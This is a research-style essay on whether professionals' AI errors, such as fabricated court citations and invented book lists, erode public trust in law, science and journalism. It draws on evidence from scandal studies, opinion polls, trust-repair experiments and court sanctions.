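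Citations may fall because scientists trust a field less, or because they have learned that a topic is less promising than it looked. To help separate these explanations, Azoulay and colleagues compared university scientists with company scientists, who presumably worry less about being associated with a tainted field. Both groups cut their citations to the retracted papers equally, but the company scientists hardly cut their citations to related papers. This suggests that some university scientists were protecting their own reputations, though the researchers couldn't rule out that they had learned the topic was less promising. The results don't show how retractions affect the public's trust in scientists.

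Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger found that eminent scientists were penalised more heavily than less distinguished ones after fraud or misconduct, but not after honest mistakes. If law works the same way, Sullivan & Cromwell's prestige may not have made its careless errors more damaging.

### Closeness to the victims

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, ran a huge Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money, until it collapsed in December 2008. In *Trust Busting* (2018), Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker used a court's list of his clients to count the victims in each area. They followed the assets of 3,951 American investment advisers, leaving out every firm alleged to have invested with him.

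Advisers whose clients lived in states with one standard deviation more Madoff victims per person lost 4.9% of the assets they managed, relative to other advisers. Across all advisers, the withdrawals came to an estimated $363 billion. The victims' own losses account for less than 5% of this, so most of the money probably belonged to people Madoff had not defrauded. Bank deposits rose by about 4% in areas with more victims, and four years later investors had still not reversed their withdrawals.

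The distrust seems to have spread through social ties. Many of the victims were Jewish, and the withdrawals were concentrated in states with both many victims and a large Jewish population. The effect on bank deposits faded within about ten miles. Gurun and colleagues conclude that the media played a smaller role, although their method would miss any distrust that national news spread evenly.

Advisers who resembled Madoff, such as those who ran private funds, lost the most business because of his fraud. Those who offered financial planning, and so probably knew their clients better, lost hardly any. This may be because their clients were a different sort of investor to begin with, but it also fits Bless and Schwarz's idea that people judge strangers by their group but judge people they know separately from it.

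The main weakness is that the fraud came to light during a financial crisis and Madoff's victims were older and richer than average, so their neighbours might have moved money to banks anyway. When Gurun and colleagues matched advisers in areas of similar age, wealth and religion, the losses were about as large. The two groups had also followed similar trends until 2008. That makes a real effect likely, but the $363 billion total is less certain because it applies one average effect to thousands of very different firms.

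A study of the Tuskegee scandal comes closer to measuring trust in a profession. For 40 years, medical researchers observed 399 black men with syphilis without treating them, although an effective treatment existed for most of that time, according to Stanford Medicine's *Tuskegee's legacy*. The public found out in 1972. Alsan and Wanamaker's *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* compares older black men with other groups, before and after the disclosure, and by how close they were to the victims. It uses survey answers about mistrust of physicians, a national survey of health care use, and death rates, according to Atlanta Black Star's *Tuskegee Experiment to Blame for Drop in Life Expectancy*.

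After the Tuskegee syphilis study was disclosed in 1972, older black men became more mistrustful, saw doctors less and died younger. Alsan and Wanamaker estimate that black men's life expectancy at age 45 fell by up to 1.5 years, about 35% of the 1980 gap between black and white men. If they are right, the harm fell mainly on the people who had lost trust.

Their comparison removes the effect of anything that changed for all older black men, or for everybody who lived near the victims. It can't remove the effect of something that happened in the 1970s only to older black men near the victims. Alsan and Wanamaker describe the disclosure as "correlated" with the changes. *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, a published comment on their work, accepts that government-backed abuse could plausibly have created mistrust of doctors, but questions how much their study adds to our knowledge.

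### When people can't go elsewhere

Investors who distrust advisers can use a bank instead, but robbery victims have only the police to call. In February 2005, the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel reported that white police officers had severely beaten Frank Jude, an unarmed black man, more than three months earlier. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) examined whether people reported less crime after the story appeared.

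They counted emergency calls about crime in 596 neighbourhoods, extended the trend from before the story, and adjusted for the season and recorded crime. People made about 110,000 calls over the following year, an estimated 22,200 fewer than expected. Black neighbourhoods accounted for 56% of the shortfall. Calls about car accidents did not fall, so people had not stopped calling the emergency number in general.

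The study compares the number of calls people made with a line predicting how many they would otherwise have made, so the result depends heavily on the choice of line. Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, showed that the result depended on one unusual week, 47 weeks after the story and the last in the data. The final point in a series can strongly affect the shape of a fitted curve. Without that week, the same analysis showed no statistically significant effect. The raw number of calls was also stable around the time of the story.

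The three sociologists replied in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting* (2020). They pointed out that crime rises from its February low as the weather warms, so the number of calls can stay flat even as calls per crime fall. When they dropped the unusual week and adjusted for temperature, they again found a significant decline. They called this "highly consistent" with their original findings, but calls now returned to the expected level within a few months, compared with more than a year in the first analysis.

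The result is weak evidence because it depends on whether the analysis adjusts for temperature. The other cases in the original study don't settle the matter, because calls in Milwaukee fell after reports of another local beating and of a police killing in New York, but rose after reports of a police killing in California.

The number of emergency calls depends on how much crime there is as well as on whether people report it, and police records of crime depend partly on the same calls. *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence* (Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses microphones that detect gunfire, which measure gun crime independently of calls. In 13 American cities, the number of emergency calls per detected gunshot fell by more than half after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Cities where more people viewed the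 police unfavourably also had fewer calls per gunshot, but the total number of calls was unrelated to opinion of the police.

The calls were about every kind of crime, so a rise in gunfire could lower this ratio even if people were just as willing to call. But the number of calls also fell by nearly a quarter, and crime victims in a national survey became more likely to give mistrust of the police as their reason for not reporting. The pandemic and the protests make 2020 difficult to interpret, but the evidence for a real loss of cooperation is stronger here than in Milwaukee. Measuring trust in lawyers by counting clients would have the same problem, since the number also depends on how many people need a lawyer.

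### What the authorities had known

In the Madoff, Milwaukee and Tuskegee scandals, an authority had known about the wrongdoing or had good reason to suspect it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulated Madoff's firm, had received evidence of the fraud since 2000 but did not act until Madoff's son turned him in. Readers in Milwaukee learned that the authorities had known immediately who was involved in the beating but had arrested nobody. The federal government had approved the Tuskegee study.

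When an institution fails to act on wrongdoing, people have a reason to distrust it as well as the culprits. Gurun and colleagues found that people more exposed to the Madoff fraud lost more confidence in the criminal justice system, though only among those with a college education or a higher income. But nobody can compare Madoff's fraud with an otherwise identical one that the regulator caught early, so the study doesn't show how much of the lost confidence came from the failure to act.

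### How AI errors differ

Honest mistakes in science did no measurable harm to related research. This should limit the spillover from AI errors, since most professionals who pass them on are careless rather than malicious. But signing citations without checking them is not quite an honest mistake as Azoulay and colleagues use the term. Their examples are errors such as contaminated materials and coding mistakes, and they classed cases in which negligence raised questions about the researchers' motives separately, as "uncertain intent". Professionals who defend an AI error after someone has exposed it, as the lawyers in *Mata* did, come closer to deliberate deception.

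AI errors also tend to do each victim little harm, and the victims rarely know one another. Madoff's clients lost fortunes, and their friends and neighbours heard about it. A Sun-Times reader who searched for a novel that didn't exist had a much less alarming story to share. Without a community of victims, distrust is unlikely to spread as it did after the Madoff fraud. The invented football match in the West Midlands case is an exception, because it affected a group with a shared identity who already had reason to feel mistreated.

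Judges, editors and opposing lawyers are much closer to fabricated citations than the public is, because they deal with some directly and hear about others from colleagues. If closeness matters as much as the Madoff study suggests, this helps explain why the clearest signs of lost trust in the AI cases come from inside the professions.

However, AI errors are numerous and similar, so they could damage trust more widely than isolated mistakes do. One explanation Azoulay and colleagues consider for their results is that people reasonably expect fraud to be widespread and mistakes to be isolated. They mention contaminated cell lines as an exception, because these can spoil the work of many laboratories that use the same material. A chatbot that invents references is similar, because thousands of other professionals use the same tool.

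The older scandals also mostly reached the public as a single shock, whereas Charlotin keeps adding new court cases to his database. If distrust fades within a few months, as it may have in Milwaukee, people could hear about another AI error before they have got over the last one. Or they could lose interest. We can't tell from studies of single shocks which is more likely.

The loss of trust should spill over more as it becomes harder to plead ignorance. A regulator or publisher that ignores repeated warnings about fabricated references will look less like a victim of new technology and more like the Securities and Exchange Commission, which also ignored repeated warnings.

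One careless AI error therefore probably does less damage to a profession than any of these scandals did to the institutions involved, and the damage may be too small to measure. A long series of similar errors that the profession knew about and tolerated could do much more. It might also harm the public, because someone who has stopped trusting lawyers but still has a legal problem may ask a chatbot instead, with no professional to check its citations.

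### Studying an AI error in the same way

There seems to be no natural experiment yet on a professional's AI error. Cases like *Mata* are hard to study this way because they made national news, leaving no unexposed group for comparison. Local cases are more promising. The Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer distributed the summer supplement with the invented books, so researchers could compare their cancellations with those at similar newspapers that didn't carry it. Where court records show who has a lawyer, researchers could also check whether more people represent themselves after a local lawyer's fabricated citations make the news, compared with neighbouring counties.

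In science, researchers could repeat the study of retractions, but they would need many more cases. Azoulay and colleagues used 1,104 retractions to estimate a 5.7% loss, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. By February 2026, publishers had acted on only about 45 of the papers in the Lancet audit. With so few cases, the margin would be roughly 13 points, too wide to distinguish a 5.7% loss from no loss.

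## What opinion surveys show

Few of the experiments measured trust in a whole profession, but pollsters have asked the public about whole professions for decades. If AI errors had badly damaged trust in lawyers, scientists or journalists, their ratings should have fallen since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and by more than those of other occupations. The polls don't show this, although they could easily miss a small loss of trust.

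### What the pollsters ask

The main polls measure different things. Gallup (2022) asked Americans to rate "the honesty and ethical standards" of people in various occupations, and counted those who answered "high" or "very high". Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 182* (2026) asked Americans how much confidence they had in groups such as scientists "to act in the best interests of the public". Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025) asked British adults whether they generally trusted each group to tell the truth.

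In Mayer and colleagues' terms, Gallup and Ipsos ask mostly about integrity, and Pew asks about something closer to benevolence. None of the three asks whether lawyers or scientists are competent or check their work. Someone who decides after reading about *Mata* that lawyers are honest but careless could give the same answers as before.

Gallup also asks people how much confidence they have in individual institutions. In *June Wave 1* (2026), the possible answers were a great deal, quite a lot, some or very little, and the usual figure combines the top two. In a separate poll, reported in *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S*, Gallup asked how much people trusted newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The figure from that poll combines "a great deal" and "a fair amount".

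The wording of a survey question greatly affects the answers. In 2025, 28% of Americans said they trusted the mass media, 17% had high confidence in newspapers, and 47% told Pew they had at least a fair amount of confidence in journalists. So only changes in the answers to the same question over time can show whether trust has fallen.

### From 2022 to the latest polls

The 2022 figures in the table are a good baseline because Gallup's ethics poll that year ended on December 2, two days after ChatGPT's release, and the other polls took place earlier. The later figures for lawyers and judges come from Gallup's December 2024 poll, and the one for journalists' ethics comes from its December 2023 poll (Gallup, 2024). The figure for doctors comes from Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings*. The media figures come from Gallup's *Media Confidence in U.S. Matches 2016 Record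 Low* and, for 2026, from *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026).

| Americans' view of | Measure | 2022 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | High ethics, Gallup | 21% | 17% (2024) |
| Judges | High ethics, Gallup | 39% | 28% (2024) |
| Journalists | High ethics, Gallup | 23% | 19% (2023) |
| Medical doctors | High ethics, Gallup | 62% | 57% (2025) |
| Mass media | Trust to report the news, Fischer | 34% | 33% (2026) |
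| Journalists | Confidence, Pew Research Center | 44% | 47% (2025) |
| Scientists | Confidence, Pew Research Center | 77% | 77% (2025) |
| Medical scientists | Confidence, Pew Research Center | 80% | 79% (2025) |
| Newspapers | High confidence, Gallup | 16% | 17% (2026) |
| Medical system | High confidence, Gallup | 38% | 28% (2026) |
| Supreme Court | High confidence, Gallup | 25% | 27% (2026) |
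| Criminal justice system | High confidence, Gallup | 14% | 17% (2026) |

Lawyers' rating fell from 21% in 2022 to 16% in December 2023, then regained one point. The 2022 rating was relatively high for lawyers, who were at 18% in both 2016 and 2017 and as low as 13% in 2009. In December 2025, Gallup found 15 of the 21 occupations it asked about at or near their lowest ratings ever, but lawyers and journalists were not among them.

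British opinion has been less stable from year to year. The share of people who trust journalists to tell the truth rose six points to 27% in 2024, according to Ipsos (2024), and was 26% in 2025. In the 2025 poll, 85% trusted doctors, 81% trusted scientists and 78% trusted judges. Ipsos did not ask about lawyers.

### Comparing professions

A fall in one profession's rating means little by itself, because it may be part of a general loss of trust. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that confidence in science had fallen no more than confidence in other institutions. *The surprising truth about trust in science* also describes the American decline as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. Someone who looks at only one profession's rating could therefore mistake a general decline for a reaction to fabricated citations.

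Lawyers' ratings in Gallup's ethics polls fell by 4 points between 2022 and 2024, about the same as the average fall of 3.9 points for the ten other occupations, excluding judges, that appear in both polls. Ratings fell by more for advertising practitioners (7 points) and police officers (6 points), so a drop of this size can occur without publicity about invented court cases.

The timing doesn't fit an effect of AI errors either. American lawyers' rating had its one clear fall in 2023, but court decisions about their AI errors were rare until 2025. *Mata* was widely reported in 2023 and could have contributed to that fall. But if AI errors were steadily damaging the profession, its rating should have fallen furthest in 2025. A large fall would probably have put lawyers on Gallup's list of occupations at or near their lowest ratings, and they were not on it.

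Judges did much worse than the other occupations, losing 11 points between 2022 and 2024. The two federal judges who withdrew error-filled orders did so in July 2025, seven months after the second poll, so those incidents cannot explain the drop.

The British figures are similar. Across the 25 groups for which Ipsos reported a change between 2024 and 2025, trust fell by an average of 3.2 points. Trust in judges fell by 3 points and in journalists by 1, while trust in scientists rose by 2. The police had the largest fall, at 11 points. Ipsos finished its interviews on November 11, 2025, and the public didn't learn until the following January that West Midlands Police had relied on a false match report from Copilot, so the fall can't have been a reaction to Copilot's part in the case.

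In Pew's polls, confidence in journalists rose three points between 2022 and 2025, while confidence in business leaders fell three points and confidence in elected officials was unchanged. Confidence in scientists dropped to 73% in 2023 but had recovered by 2024, even as invented references in scientific papers were increasing quickly. Most people had no way of knowing about those references, because the Lancet audit and most other large counts appeared in 2026, after Pew's latest poll. The stable confidence in scientists is therefore not evidence that the public would be unconcerned about invented references if it knew of them.

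Confidence in the medical system fell by 10 percentage points between 2022 and 2026, more than for almost any other institution in Gallup's list, while the average for 14 institutions stayed at about 27%. *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) reports that this average has been below 30% for five years in a row. Medicine has had far fewer publicised cases of fabricated citations than law, so the ranking is close to the opposite of what a simple theory of AI errors would predict.

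Much of medicine's decline also came before ChatGPT. Confidence in the medical system jumped to 51% in 2020, in the first months of the pandemic, but had fallen to 38% by June 2022. Doctors' ethics rating fell from 77% in 2020 to 62% in 2022 and 53% in 2024, before recovering to 57%.

These comparisons are rough because nobody has ranked professions by how much the public has heard about their AI errors, and the occupations used for comparison had problems of their own. If trust in bankers fell for some unrelated reason, a real loss of trust in lawyers would look normal by comparison.

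### Politics moves the same numbers

Americans' opinions of the media and the courts depend heavily on which party they support. Trust in the mass media rose from 28% in 2025 to 33% in September 2026. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, attributes the rise mainly to Republicans, whose trust jumped from 8% to 22%, according to Fischer. Democrats' trust slipped from 51% to 50%. Ars Technica published invented quotations during that year, but any harm they did can't be detected in a national figure that changed so much because of one party.

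Survey answers about courts are even harder to interpret, because people asked about "the courts" may be thinking mainly of the Supreme Court. In 2024, 35% of Americans had confidence in their judicial system and courts, down 24 percentage points in four years. ABC News' *Americans' trust in nation's court system hits record low, survey finds* notes that the decline followed the end of the nationwide right to abortion and the indictment of Donald Trump. Gallup has recorded steeper falls over a similar period in only a few countries, including Myanmar around its return to military rule.

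The newest polls also show that Americans have a low opinion of their judges. Jones (2026), in *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low*, reports that 33% of Americans approve of the Supreme Court, the lowest share in 26 years. Jones (2026), in *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths*, reports that trust in the judicial branch was also at a record low in October. Trust in Congress and the presidency was at a record low too, which suggests a general loss of trust in government. None of the poll questions was specifically about the trial courts, where nearly all the fabricated citations have turned up.

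Lawyers are a better subject for this kind of research. In 2025, Gallup found no significant difference between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of lawyers, but a 33-point gap for journalists. A change of president or a controversial ruling should therefore affect lawyers' ratings less, and any effect of AI errors should be easier to see.

### How small a loss a poll can detect

Polls also have sampling error, because two random groups of people will give slightly different answers even if public opinion hasn't changed. Suppose 20% of the public rates lawyers highly, and a pollster interviews 1,000 people in each of two years. The difference between the two results will be smaller than this in 95% of such pairs:

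1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

The threshold is higher for Gallup's polls because the formula assumes a simple random sample, while Gallup weights its answers to match the population, which adds uncertainty. For a sample of about 1,000, Gallup reports a margin of error of 4 points instead of the 3.1 for a simple random sample, which raises the threshold to about 4.5 points. In 2022, Gallup also asked about each occupation in only about 85% of its interviews, which brings the threshold close to 5. The lawyers' five-point fall in 2023 only just reaches that threshold, and their four-point fall between 2022 and 2024 does not.

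Even a change that passes the test may be due to chance. A pollster who compares 20 occupations with the year before should expect about one to pass at this 5% level even if trust in none of them has changed. A reporter looking for a story about AI and lawyers could easily pick out that result.

The opposite mistake, missing a real drop in trust, is at least as likely. Suppose trust in lawyers follows a bell curve, and the 20% of people with the most trust give lawyers a high rating. If everyone's trust fell by 0.1 standard deviations, about as much as in the German newspaper experiment, that share would drop to 17.3%. Two simple random polls of 1,000 people each would detect the drop only about a third of the time. A pollster would need about 3,300 people in each poll to detect it four times out of five. If only half the public had heard about the errors, the drop would be about half as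 large and much harder to detect.

Polls are much better at ruling out a large fall. A fall of 0.5 standard deviations would take the share from 20% to about 9%, and none of the Gallup figures since 2006 in the table or the trend before it is anywhere near that low. AI errors have therefore probably done no more than modest damage to the public's view of lawyers' ethics. Something else could have improved that view at the same time, but this seems unlikely because most occupations' ratings were falling.

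### Who answers for an AI summary of the news

Journalists can also lose trust over AI errors they did not make. AI assistants summarise news articles and name the outlet, so a reader who spots a mistake has to decide whether the assistant or the outlet made it. In a 2025 survey by the BBC and Ipsos, 36% of UK adults held AI providers responsible for the accuracy of such summaries, and 23% held news providers responsible. Yet 35% agreed that the news source cited in a summary should be held responsible for errors in it.

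The last two figures are compatible, since a person can hold the AI company mainly responsible and still expect the named source to answer for the mistake. That expectation is a heavy burden for a newspaper that published an accurate article and had no control over the summary. The Sun-Times was in a similar position over its summer reading list.

As with the hospitals, people can hold a news outlet responsible without distrusting it. The BBC also has a stake in the finding, which supports its case for more control over how AI assistants use its journalism. Still, the answers suggest that a newsroom could be blamed for AI errors even if it uses no AI itself.

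In Longoni and colleagues' experiments, one algorithm's failure counted against another, but here a tool's failure could count against a professional merely because the tool cited their work. Researchers who study trust in journalism should therefore ask readers who they think made the error. Otherwise, the researchers may record a loss of trust in reporters that is based on a misunderstanding.

### Is AI eroding respect for expertise?

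Some people make the broader claim that AI is eroding respect for experts in general. This could happen without any errors if people who have a chatbot see less need for a doctor or a lawyer. A 2026 poll of 15,428 people by Use.AI gives the claim some support, but the company has an interest in the subject because a finding that people now turn to AI before experts would be good publicity for AI products.

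A sample of 15,428 people keeps the sampling error below one percentage point, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if a poll attracts people who are unusually keen on AI or asks leading questions. Pew's survey of 5,111 people is better evidence because Pew has asked Americans the same question since 2016 and doesn't sell a chatbot.

In a 2026 study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, by contrast, people who used AI to work out what was wrong with them tended to have more trust in physicians. This correlation has several possible explanations. The AI may have given advice that a doctor later confirmed, or told people to see a doctor. People who take a close interest in their health may also be more likely both to consult chatbots and to think well of medicine. Still, the finding suggests that asking a chatbot about a symptom doesn't necessarily mean someone has given up on doctors.

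Long-running polls don't show a general collapse of trust in experts either. In a survey by Ipsos (2026), an average of 58% of people across 31 countries called doctors trustworthy, and 57% said the same of scientists. Two years earlier, Ipsos' *Trustworthiness* reported averages of 58% and 56% across a slightly different set of 32 countries. Doctors and scientists stayed at the top of the list while chatbots spread around the world.

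Ipsos first asked about AI chatbots in 2026, when 23% of people found them trustworthy and 40% found them untrustworthy. A majority distrusted them in nine countries, all English-speaking or in Europe. There is no earlier figure, so nobody can tell how much of this distrust came from hallucinations and how much was there from the start. If people were transferring their respect from experts to AI, chatbots should have rated higher. But people use many things they don't trust much, so the low rating doesn't guarantee that they will keep going to their doctor.

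## How trust is repaired, and what keeps an institution legitimate

Trust repair means trying to regain trust after a failure, for example by apologising, paying compensation or changing an organisation's rules. Psychologists have tested several ways for individuals to repair trust, but there is little evidence about whole professions. A profession also has to keep its legitimacy, because it relies on the public to accept its right to decide who may practise and to punish its members.

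### Apology or denial

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, tested whether an apology or a denial repairs trust better. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who ran the academic advising experiment.) In the 2004 paper's first experiment, 200 students played a manager hiring a tax accountant and watched a video of a job interview. The interviewer said that people at the applicant's last firm had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. In half the versions, the accusation was that she didn't know the tax rules well enough, a failure of ability. In the other half, it was that she had done it on purpose, a failure of integrity. She then either apologised, accepting responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

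In a second experiment, 444 students saw the same interviews and then read that the state accountancy board had found her guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, for the unproven accusation and the guilty verdict.

| Accusation | Her integrity, after apology | Her integrity, after denial | Willingness to hire her, after apology | Willingness to hire her, after denial |
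|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, unproven | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Dishonesty, unproven | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Ignorance, found guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Dishonesty, found guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |

While the accusation was unproven, apologizing worked better than denial if the accusation was of ignorance, but denial worked better if it was of dishonesty. Kim and colleagues explain that people draw different conclusions from a single mistake than from a single act of cheating. Good accountants sometimes make mistakes, so admitting one doesn't prove incompetence, and people can believe a promise to do better. But people think only dishonest accountants cheat, so admitting to cheating outweighs any promise. *Denials and apologies* also found that denial works better after a failure of integrity, especially when people find it credible.

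Denial would be a bad choice for a lawyer who has cited an invented case, because anyone can look the case up. The lawyer is in the same position as the accountant whom the board found guilty. Denial no longer protected the accountant's reputation for integrity, and students were much less willing to hire her than if she had apologised. Kim and colleagues stress that on most of their measures, students hardly penalised her for lying about deliberate cheating. But the decision to hire, where the lie did hurt her, is the measure most like a client's choice of lawyer.

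Even the better response did not fully restore trust. In a pilot study, 71 other students rated the applicant just before and just after they heard the accusation. When she was accused of ignorance, their willingness to hire her fell from 5.28 to 3.26. The rating of 4.56 after an apology therefore recovered about two-thirds of the loss. The students rated only this one applicant, who was a stranger to them, and were not asked about their views of accountants in general.

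### Blaming the tool

Saying "the AI did it" admits the error but blames something other than the person who made it. *When More Blame is Better than Less* (Kim, Dirks and colleagues, 2006) tested this kind of apology on 189 students, using the case of another accountant who had misfiled a tax return. Trust recovered more when she blamed herself for a failure of ability, but for a failure of integrity it recovered more when she blamed outside causes. The researchers suggest that dishonesty is so damaging that even an excuse people doubt can be worth making.

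So whether blaming a chatbot helps a lawyer depends on what people suspect. If they think the lawyer deliberately made up a case, the chatbot is a much more innocent explanation. The judges in *Ayinde* considered both possibilities. But fabricated citations are now so closely linked with AI that few people are likely to suspect deliberate invention. They are more likely to ask why the lawyer didn't check, and for that failure the 2006 results suggest that accepting the blame works better. A lawyer can also explain that a chatbot invented the case while accepting full responsibility for filing it. Benj Edwards's statement after the Ars Technica error came close to this, but nobody seems to have tested the combination.

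Chen, Luo and Yin (2025) ran the nearest experiment with AI, reported in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* They asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil supplements. After its advice conflicted with what they already knew, their average trust in the AI doctor fell from 5.35 to 3.19 out of 7. The AI doctor then blamed either itself, for retrieving inaccurate information, or the user, for not providing enough information. Trust recovered to 3.99 when it blamed itself and 3.77 when it blamed the user, a small difference (d of about 0.18).

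The difference came entirely from the versions in which the AI appeared as an ordinary ChatGPT window. In those versions, trust was 3.96 when the AI blamed itself and 3.49 when it blamed the user. When the AI doctor looked human, trust was about the same for both explanations (4.01 and 4.06). Chen and colleagues suggest that people expect a technical tool to correct itself but judge a human-like doctor more like a person.

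These results are only a rough guide to what a lawyer should say, because the speaker was the AI itself and the "outside cause" it blamed was the person it had failed. Blaming a chatbot is much less insulting to a client than blaming the client. The experiment shows how hard repair can be, since participants regained less than a third of the trust they had lost. They also received either detailed advice or sympathy along with the explanation, so the explanation alone might have restored even less.

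Trust may depend more on whether people expect the error to recur than on whom the apology blames. In two experiments, *A cognitive process model of trust repair* found that extensive apologies restored trust by persuading people that the cause was unlikely to recur. Compensation and changes in how an organisation works had a similar effect. If a lawyer blames a chatbot but plans to go on using it in the same way, the client can expect the problem to recur, because language models still invent cases. Saying that a second person now looks up every case before filing gives the client a reason to expect fewer errors.

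### What organisations can do

Organisations have options that individuals lack, such as dismissing people, changing the rules or inviting outsiders to inspect their work. Gillespie and Dietz (2009), in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, propose four stages:

1. Respond at once, by acknowledging the failure, expressing regret, announcing an investigation and stopping any continuing harm.
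2. Find out what caused the failure, including any weaknesses in management and rules, and publish the findings.
3. Apologise, compensate the people harmed and make reforms that address those causes.
4. Check whether the reforms are working, and fix what isn't.

They expect controls and penalties to matter more after a failure of integrity, and demonstrations of skill to matter more after a failure of ability. They also think people find voluntary reforms more convincing than imposed ones, because an organisation that changes only under orders may resume its old behaviour when it is no longer monitored. They cite Nakayachi and Watabe (2005), who found that voluntary monitoring and penalties helped restore consumers' trust in a company.

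Gillespie and Dietz warn against blaming one person before the investigation is complete. Their example is Nick Leeson, whose trading losses destroyed Barings Bank. He could take such risks only because the bank's controls were so weak. Similarly, Marco Buscaglia's admission that he was entirely to blame for the invented books doesn't explain why nobody at the syndicate or the newspapers looked up a single title. Sullivan & Cromwell followed the first two stages more closely, because its letter also admitted that the firm's ordinary citation check had failed. None of the organisations involved in these errors seems to have published an evaluation of its reforms, the fourth stage.

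Gillespie and Dietz developed this theory for employees and did not test it. Employees often know how their organisation works, but a newspaper's readers may never see the investigation. Trust in a profession is also harder to repair than trust in a company because nobody runs a profession. No one can apologise on behalf of all lawyers or order every law firm to check its citations, so repairing trust falls to courts, regulators and employers.

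### Whether reform restores trust in a profession

In the 2010s, researchers repeated many published psychology experiments and often failed to get the same results. Psychologists responded with reforms such as registering their plans before collecting data and publishing the data afterwards. *The "Replication Crisis" and Trust in Psychological Science* (Methner, Dahme and Menzel, 2023) tested whether learning about these reforms affects trust in psychology by showing 390 people in Germany one of two videos. One spent seven and a half minutes on the failures and their causes, and the other added three and a half minutes on the reforms.

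People who learned about the reforms trusted psychology researchers slightly more (5.2 out of 7, compared with 5.0, d = 0.26). They also trusted current findings more (5.3 compared with 5.0), but trusted findings from before the crisis much less (3.7 compared with 4.4), a larger change than either gain. When a profession explains why it needs new safeguards, people also learn what was wrong with its old work. A law firm that announces it now checks every citation might likewise lead clients to wonder about its earlier filings.

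The experiment measured trust in a profession, which is rare in this field, but it can't show that the reforms repaired the damage, because every participant heard about the crisis and there was no group whose trust was intact. Methner and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which participants who read that only 39 of 100 studies had held up trusted psychologists much less than those who read that 83% had. In those experiments and others, short texts about more open research practices did not restore trust. News reports about reforms are usually closer in length to those texts than to an eleven-minute video.

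Participants also answered immediately after the video, and most were probably more interested in science than the average German. About 88% had never heard of the crisis. They learned of it from the same video that explained the reforms, so they may have trusted psychologists less after watching than before.

### Whether penalties reduce errors

Courts have punished lawyers more heavily as cases have multiplied. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which a court ordered the lawyers to pay more than $30,000 of the other side's legal fees, double costs, and $15,000 each, and referred them for possible disciplinary proceedings. NexLaw (2026), a legal AI company, lists an $86,000 penalty for repeated misuse of AI in *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*. In New York's first appeal decision on the subject, the court imposed a $5,000 penalty partly to deter other lawyers,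 according to the New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that judges raised the penalties because milder ones had failed to deter, and describes them as uneven. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) points out that the number of cases has kept growing anyway, but this is a running total, which can only go up. The number of new cases per quarter fell during 2026, and penalties may be another reason for that.

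The legal writer Bryan Garner argues that lawyers who have been penalized themselves are unlikely to skip the citation check again. Only five of the hundred or so lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared more than once. But the country has more than a million lawyers, so even that rate means a lawyer with one such case is far more likely to have another than other lawyers are to have one. Some of the repeat cases may have begun before any court had imposed a penalty, which would make them poor evidence against deterrence.

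The deterrent effect of a penalty also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that checking a brief takes $300 worth of a lawyer's time, that 5% of unchecked briefs contain an invented case, and that someone catches half of those. With a $5,000 fine, skipping the check costs the lawyer 0.05 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $125 on average, so a lawyer who cares only about money will skip it. Tripling the fine raises that cost to $375 and makes checking worthwhile. If someone caught every fake, a fine of just over $6,000 would be enough. The risk to the lawyer's reputation is a further deterrent in either case.

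Some judges are trying to catch more fake citations by giving lawyers more reason to check their opponents' filings. According to the ABA Journal, several courts have faulted lawyers for missing fake citations in the other side's filings. Courts may deny these lawyers' requests even without penalizing them. A member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee told the journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a "slippery slope".

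Nobody seems to have measured whether penalising lawyers for AI errors restores clients' trust. Judges usually intend these penalties to influence other lawyers. In January 2026, for example, a federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered a lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a "lesson", according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine*. The order may well have taught the group something, but few clients will have heard about it.

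### Rules, databases and screening

Since June 15, 2026, Florida has required anyone who signs a court filing, with or without a lawyer, to certify that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited" (Supreme Court of Florida, *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, 2026). If an authority doesn't exist or is cited inaccurately, judges can impose penalties that include reprimand, legal fees and dismissal of the case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) links the rule to the burden AI hallucinations place on court staff.

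The amended rule doesn't mention AI. It replaced local orders that required people to disclose their use of AI, and Florida courts may no longer issue such orders. This makes sense, because an invented case does the same harm whether a person or AI invented it, and lawyers who use AI carefully no longer risk a penalty for not disclosing it. New York's Part 161, by contrast, applies specifically to people who use AI. They must understand what the technology can and can't do and make sure that their filings contain no fictitious authorities (New York Daily Record, 2026).

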